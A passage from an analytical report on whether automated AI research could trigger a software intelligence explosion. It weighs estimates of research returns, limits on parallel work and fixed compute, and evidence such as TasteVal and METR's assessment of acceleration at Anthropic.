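| 4-fold | day 70 | day 60 | day 56 |
| 8-fold | day 125 | day 90 | day 77 |
| 32-fold | day 296 | day 150 | day 112 |
| 1,024-fold | day 1,605 | day 300 | day 162 |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first two months. By the end of the first year, growth would be much slower by comparison in the case where r is 0.7, while the case where r is 1.3 would have passed day 203, when the equation gives an infinite result. Duplicated research makes the differences smaller. With λ at 0.5, each doubling would take 0.92 times as long as the last when r is 1.3, and 1.16 times as long when r is 0.7.

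The starting pace matters too. Even with r at 0.7, efficiency in this example rises 32-fold in under ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that better software and more computing power together now improve AI 64-fold a year, a pace they consider comparable. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, there would be about 30 doublings in the first year, so progress could slow down from the first day and still be much faster than it is now.

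### The case for an r above 1

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 1 to 4. They start from the estimates for image classifiers, chess engines and solvers, most of which are above 1, and add a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second would give an r of about 4.

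That last figure is weak for two reasons. The 28 percent applies to problems with a billion items. For problems with a thousand items, the median improvement was 6 percent, and the same division gives an r of about 0.9. Also, most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then argue that the true r is higher than these estimates, because measures of efficiency leave out much of what makes AI more useful. For example, developers can improve a model after its main training, or use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. They think each could as much as double r. Later estimates for language models range from 0.96 to 1.89 without such adjustments, so the case for acceleration depends a good deal on whether the adjustments are right.

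Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held progress back, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

### A starting speed and a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds a jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over the research, and a ceiling on how efficient software can become. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume, based on a small survey of AI researchers and several rough calculations, that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

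Their median r of 1.2 is the result of a series of adjustments.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Start with the estimate for training image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of models trained more efficiently | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove gains that relied on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
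| Allow for easy gains used up before full automation | 1.2 |

Without the second step, which rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, the other steps would give an r of only about 0.6. The fifth step may be too small. Forethought based it on image classifiers, but Gundlach and colleagues later found that most of the gain in training language models came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. Forethought allows for errors of this size by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent.

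In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought places the ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. It assumes that such a system takes 10^28 operations to train. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Training could also become more efficient than human learning, because people take in little information for the size of their brains, and much of it has nothing to do with AI research. Forethought guesses that overcoming such limits would multiply the gain by a further 10^4 to 10^10.

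No measured gain comes close to these numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Guesses about distant limits can also be badly wrong. Many researchers expected better methods to bring the exponent of matrix multiplication down to 2, until OpenAI's proof of November 2026 showed that no method can get below 9/4.

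Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and measured the results in years of AI progress from all sources at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of AI progress corresponds to six years of software progress.

| Progress | Chance of achieving it within one year | Chance of achieving it within four months |
|---|---|---|
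| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures depend mostly on the assumed starting speed-up. If progress continued at a constant pace after automation, three years' progress in one year would require a starting speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 percent chance under Forethought's assumptions. Ten years' progress would require at least 20, which has a 17 percent chance. These chances are almost the same as the model's results because the runs that speed up and those that slow down roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21 percent instead of 41 percent, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible.

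With every parameter at its median, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency. By then, progress is less than a third faster than it was just after automation. It slows from there, though it stays fast for a long time.

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the process to end sooner, doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. At a constant r of 1.3 and with no duplication, a tenfold improvement would make progress only 70 percent faster than at the start. An r slightly above 1 would therefore have to last through many doublings to produce a dramatic acceleration.

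### More copies or a smarter model

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single number, so a large enough group of weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Extra copies help when researchers can divide up the work, for example to test hundreds of settings of a training program. They help much less when every copy has the same blind spot. The agents given the research questions from two unpublished papers had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working, and a thousand more copies might have persisted with them too. A smarter model might have recognized the problem early and needed fewer experiments. In the apple-picking analogy, a smarter model can reach higher branches rather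 than just picking the lower ones faster, as extra copies do.

Forethought accounts for this difference by converting gains in capability into an equivalent number of copies. A more capable model counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would. Forethought assumes that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a better model, is equivalent to about two such doublings. This assumption raises r from 1.4 to 2.8 in the table of adjustments. The conversion makes sense for small differences in ability, but not for a task that no number of copies of the old model could do.

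### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, and greater capability adds to those tasks. Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. How severe the bottleneck is depends on how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about this, unlimited AI work on half of the tasks would raise research output to at most 6 times what people achieve alone, and unlimited AI work on 90 percent of them would raise it to at most about 370 times. If work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another at all, the limits would be 2 and 10 times.

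If capability is the only thing that improves, the chips do the same amount of work, spread over more tasks. Total research effort doesn't grow, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Each condition requires its own version of r to be above 1. For efficiency, r is the 1.07 that Tadepalli calculated from growth in efficiency and staff. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, because nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

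Turning time horizons into a share of research work requires knowing how much of the work consists of long tasks. In METR's collection, the share of working hours spent on tasks above a given length falls by about 60 percent each time that length doubles, at least for tasks longer than four hours. Each doubling of the time horizon would then automate 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. In the formula, 1.31 represents this pattern, 0.39 represents how poorly tasks substitute for one another, and 0.86 is the growth of research staff:

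r for capability = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Both values are above 1, but both are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and the model leaves out both the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility that AI takes over every research task, so the figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower r of the two in 80 percent of draws. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did 85 percent of the time in the fifth with the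 fastest growth.

Even so, capability may be a bigger obstacle than these results suggest. The pattern for long tasks comes from only 15 tasks, and the longest took people 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. If Tadepalli had fitted the pattern to all tasks above one hour, r for capability would be about 1.4. If tasks also could not substitute for one another at all, r would be about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. Ord notes that a system perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test could in principle have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

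### Help from other fields

Models with fixed chips leave out improvements that come from outside software research. For example, better software could help design better chips, which would then run more automated researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that these two kinds of feedback can together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. This means the model predicts ever faster growth until something it leaves out limits it.

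In an earlier note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add up the r of each loop to show how several loops can speed up progress when one alone would not. If software had an r of 0.8 and chip design contributed 0.5, the total would be 1.3 and progress would speed up. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with automated chip design, and 90 percent if robots also built the chips. These are rough judgments that ignore regulation and other delays caused by people.

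A sum above 1 implies acceleration, but not how soon it would come. Developers can use better software almost immediately, while new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. So a combined loop may be more likely to accelerate than software alone, but take much longer to do so.

### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Ord objects that real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 meters away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound must cross the room before the system can amplify it again. In AI research, a round of feedback can include designing a model, training it and putting it to work, which may take months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

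Suppose every round takes three months. If each round doubles the software's efficiency, growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year. If the gains instead increase each round, from 2-fold to 3-fold, 4-fold, 5-fold and so on, efficiency rises 120-fold in the first year and 3,024-fold in the second. That is faster than any exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. The simple equation predicts that efficiency reaches infinity by a certain date when r is above 1, but for that to happen, the length of the rounds would have to shrink toward zero quickly enough. If they took 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years.

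Ord considers it very unlikely that rounds of improvement could become arbitrarily short. Some improvements are quick, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, but they probably run out unless the model itself improves. Leading models can take three months or more to train. Ord therefore expects progress to speed up while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as the software approaches some limit.

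Forethought also considered training time and found that it made little difference. In that version of the model, developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training whenever progress speeds up. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays at about 57 percent. This result assumes that developers can keep shortening training for as long as they need to, an assumption Ord rejects. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could instead keep improving one model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far that could go.

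Ord's argument implies a limit on how fast progress could eventually become, but it doesn't show that r is below 1 or that the limit is low. If training took two weeks and each new model were twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would still rise more than 60-million-fold in a year, unless it reached a ceiling first. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers even if progress never accelerated further.

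### How close the loop is now

Researchers can look for the feedback loop before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculate that if each point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive, progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

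By that estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues find it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and 9 percent may be too high, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't do twice as much research if they spend most of the day waiting for experiments.

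## How much a far larger research workforce can do at once

Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a developer could start thousands of copies on chips it already owns. No field in the historical record has grown that fast. Research effort worldwide rises by less than 5 percent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and even OpenAI's staff has only a little more than doubled each year.

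### A thousand times as many researchers overnight

Suppose a field's efficiency has been doubling every year, and λ and β are both 0.5. One night its workforce grows 1,000-fold and then stays constant. (This leaves out the self-improving loop, in which better software would keep adding researchers.)

Jones's equation implies that progress starts about 32 times faster, since 1,000^0.5 is about 32. If that pace lasted, the first year would bring 32 doublings, but each doubling makes further ideas harder to find and lowers the growth rate by 29 percent.

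With constant research effort, A^β, which here is the square root of efficiency, rises by the same amount every day. Let efficiency be 1 on the night of the surge. The old workforce would have raised the square root by 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, in a year. The new one raises it 32 times as fast, by about 11. After a year the square root is 12 and efficiency is about 143, just over seven doublings.

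| Efficiency | Reached on day |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 |
| 4-fold | 33 |
| 8-fold | 61 |
| 16-fold | 100 |
| 32-fold | 155 |
| 64-fold | 233 |
| 128-fold | 343 |

The second year brings fewer than two doublings. After about 2.8 years, efficiency is 1,000 times its starting level, and growth is back to one doubling a year and still slowing. The surge fits ten years of progress into less than three, with half of it in the first five months. If the workforce had instead kept doubling every year, as it must have done before to keep growth steady, efficiency would have caught up with the surge scenario in the fifteenth year.

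Other values of λ and β give different results even if r, their ratio, stays at 1.

| λ and β | Starting speed-up | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6-fold | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 9.4 |

The starting speeds differ by a factor of almost 180, but the number of doublings in the first year differs by a factor of only 2.4, because a faster start uses up the easy ideas sooner.

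### Stretching the estimates of λ

The best estimate of λ, 0.39, comes from Stockfish. With the chess values of λ and β, a 1,000-fold increase in the research workforce would initially make progress 15 times faster and produce about five doublings in the first year. But the number of Stockfish tests rose only about tenfold, over more than a decade, so this calculation extends the estimate far beyond its data.

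Estimates from other fields are too imprecise to help. For the American economy, λ is estimated at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. For image classifiers, the central estimate is 1.41. At that value, progress would start 17,000 times faster, and efficiency would double in about 45 minutes. Nobody could train and test a new classifier from scratch many times over in 45 minutes, so λ can't be that high for a workforce this large.

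Duplicated work would probably also be more common than in fields that grew over decades, because a workforce that multiplies suddenly has had no time to divide up the problems.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Any λ above zero implies, strangely, that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In the surge example, about four billion times the original workforce would double efficiency in ten minutes.

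Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Duplicating a research team also doesn't double its output the way duplicating a factory does, because two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge.

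A field, then, can use only so many researchers at any given time. Trammell calls the tools that raise this limit "parallelization technology." An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for working in parallel. If the field in the surge example could use only 100 times its original workforce, the rest of the added researchers would contribute nothing. Progress would start 10 times faster, and the first year would bring 4.3 doublings instead of 7.2.

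Better technology can raise the limit, so what happens after automation depends on how quickly it rises.

| Growth of the limit on parallel research | Result if r is high enough for an explosion in Jones's equation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The explosion happens as before |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than research effort | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
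| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before automation, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

If r is too low, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either. So the limit weakens the case for acceleration but doesn't strengthen the case against a slowdown. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back before the limit could, so past growth rates can't show where the limit lies.

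The limit exists partly because some steps have to wait for others. A training run is a long sequence of calculations, each using the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but past a certain point they don't make each experiment finish sooner. This is similar to Ord's objection about how long each round of improvement takes.

The other reason is coordination, where AI systems have some advantages over people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of education, and they can exchange code and experiment records. Trammell expects this could raise the limit a great deal in a single jump. But copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had this problem,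 soon converging on a few approaches unless researchers assigned them different ones. That fix was simple, which suggests that today's coordination problems are partly due to poor organization. Trammell also expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

### A fixed supply of experiments

A surge in the number of researchers doesn't increase the number of chips available to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. They are complements if every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, however much thought has gone into it.

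The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily companies can substitute computing power for researchers. If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, companies use about σ percent more of it per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The next table repeats the surge calculation with 1,000 times as many researchers and a fixed stock of chips. It uses the standard formula for combining two inputs, with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for computing power.

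| σ | Increase in research effort | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 2.58 | 175-fold | 5.0 |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would raise research effort only 1.5-fold. There is a limit like this whenever σ is below 1, and self-improving software can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

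They estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with its price relative to wages. In their first model, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could substitute for employees.

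Their second model measures computing power by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing. The estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

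The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what the second model is about. The first estimate isn't secure either. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

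### What fixed chips do to r

Ho and Whitfill took the middle case, in which σ is exactly 1. Research effort is then

K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

where K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers. If the researchers are copies of the software and K is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles L but raises research effort by only 26 percent. In the equation for a self-supplying technology, λ shrinks to λ/3, so progress accelerates only if r ÷ 3 is above 1.

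This cuts their estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 and from 0.96 to 0.32 for language models, and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The top of their highest range, 3.21 for language models, would barely pass.

Forethought made a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Using Ho and Whitfill's discount instead would lower Forethought's median r from 1.2 to about 0.5, and its central case would slow down from the start. The size of this adjustment therefore matters more than most disagreements over how to measure past progress. No such discount applies in the long run if the inputs are substitutes, as in Whitfill and Wu's first model, but if they are complements, no realistic value of r is enough to prevent a slowdown.

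### Getting more from each experiment

The discount assumes that automated researchers learn as much from each experiment as people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished research problems, including choosing training text and training language models. The AI system under test could only propose experiments and interpret their results. A separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran the experiments on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

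The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach an equally good result (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The efficiency of the leading models on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If AI research as a whole followed the same trend, a year of improvement in judgment would have the same effect as making the experiment chips 16 times faster.

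When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development, the probability that better research judgment alone leads to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and several of their own results are reasons to doubt it. The quality of the AI models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the best human experts, the AI models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise.

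None of 540 final solutions from the models contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the problems may not have required one. The problems also had quick, reliable scores and needed only one chip, unlike research on ideas whose benefits appear only in very large models.

Another of their tests comes close to measuring whether thinking can replace computing power. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting, it got 1.38 times as much out of each hour of chip time, and the total cost rose 53 percent. But the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

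TasteVal gives every researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems. That skill is harder to test because researchers often disagree about which proposals are promising. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with those preferences only 77 percent of the time. TASTE also can't measure whether the preferred research would have turned out better.

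### What Anthropic has disclosed

AI companies report that agents already do much of their research work, but this share is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the speedup also depends on how productive AI is at its tasks and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

Figures for code output are hard to interpret for the same reason. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise total code output only up to a fixed limit. If output rises beyond that limit, the bottleneck may be weaker, or researchers may be writing code that would not have been worth their time before.

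Staff surveys are another common source of evidence. According to a post by wunan, heavy users reported a median twofold productivity gain in one Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model). In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work.

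The best available evidence on a laboratory's overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

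METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report called a more than twofold speed-up plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that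 the threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is weak evidence about a 1,000-fold surge. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If λ is 0.5, that speedup requires only three times as much research effort, which may be far below any limit on parallel work. Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing throughout, so we can't tell from its record how much a fixed stock would hold research back.

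### Experiments that could measure the limits

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Rerunning the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise that limit.

A larger group would also reach harder ideas sooner, and the resulting slowdown could look like duplication. One way to separate the two effects is to compare how long each group takes to reach the same early milestone, since every group has made about the same amount of progress by then. With λ at 0.5, 100 agents should get there ten times as fast as a single agent. If 1,000 agents were no faster than 100, the limit would be somewhere around 100.

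The same experiment could measure the effect of scarce computing power by giving each agent its own chips in one version and having all the agents share a fixed number in another. If larger groups made more progress only when each agent had its own chips, thinking and experiments would be complements. Ho and Whitfill suggested a similar test with human researchers and randomly assigned computing budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

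Small experiments would still not show whether the improvements work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how often methods that succeed in small training runs succeed in large ones. But a full-scale test takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organizations have.
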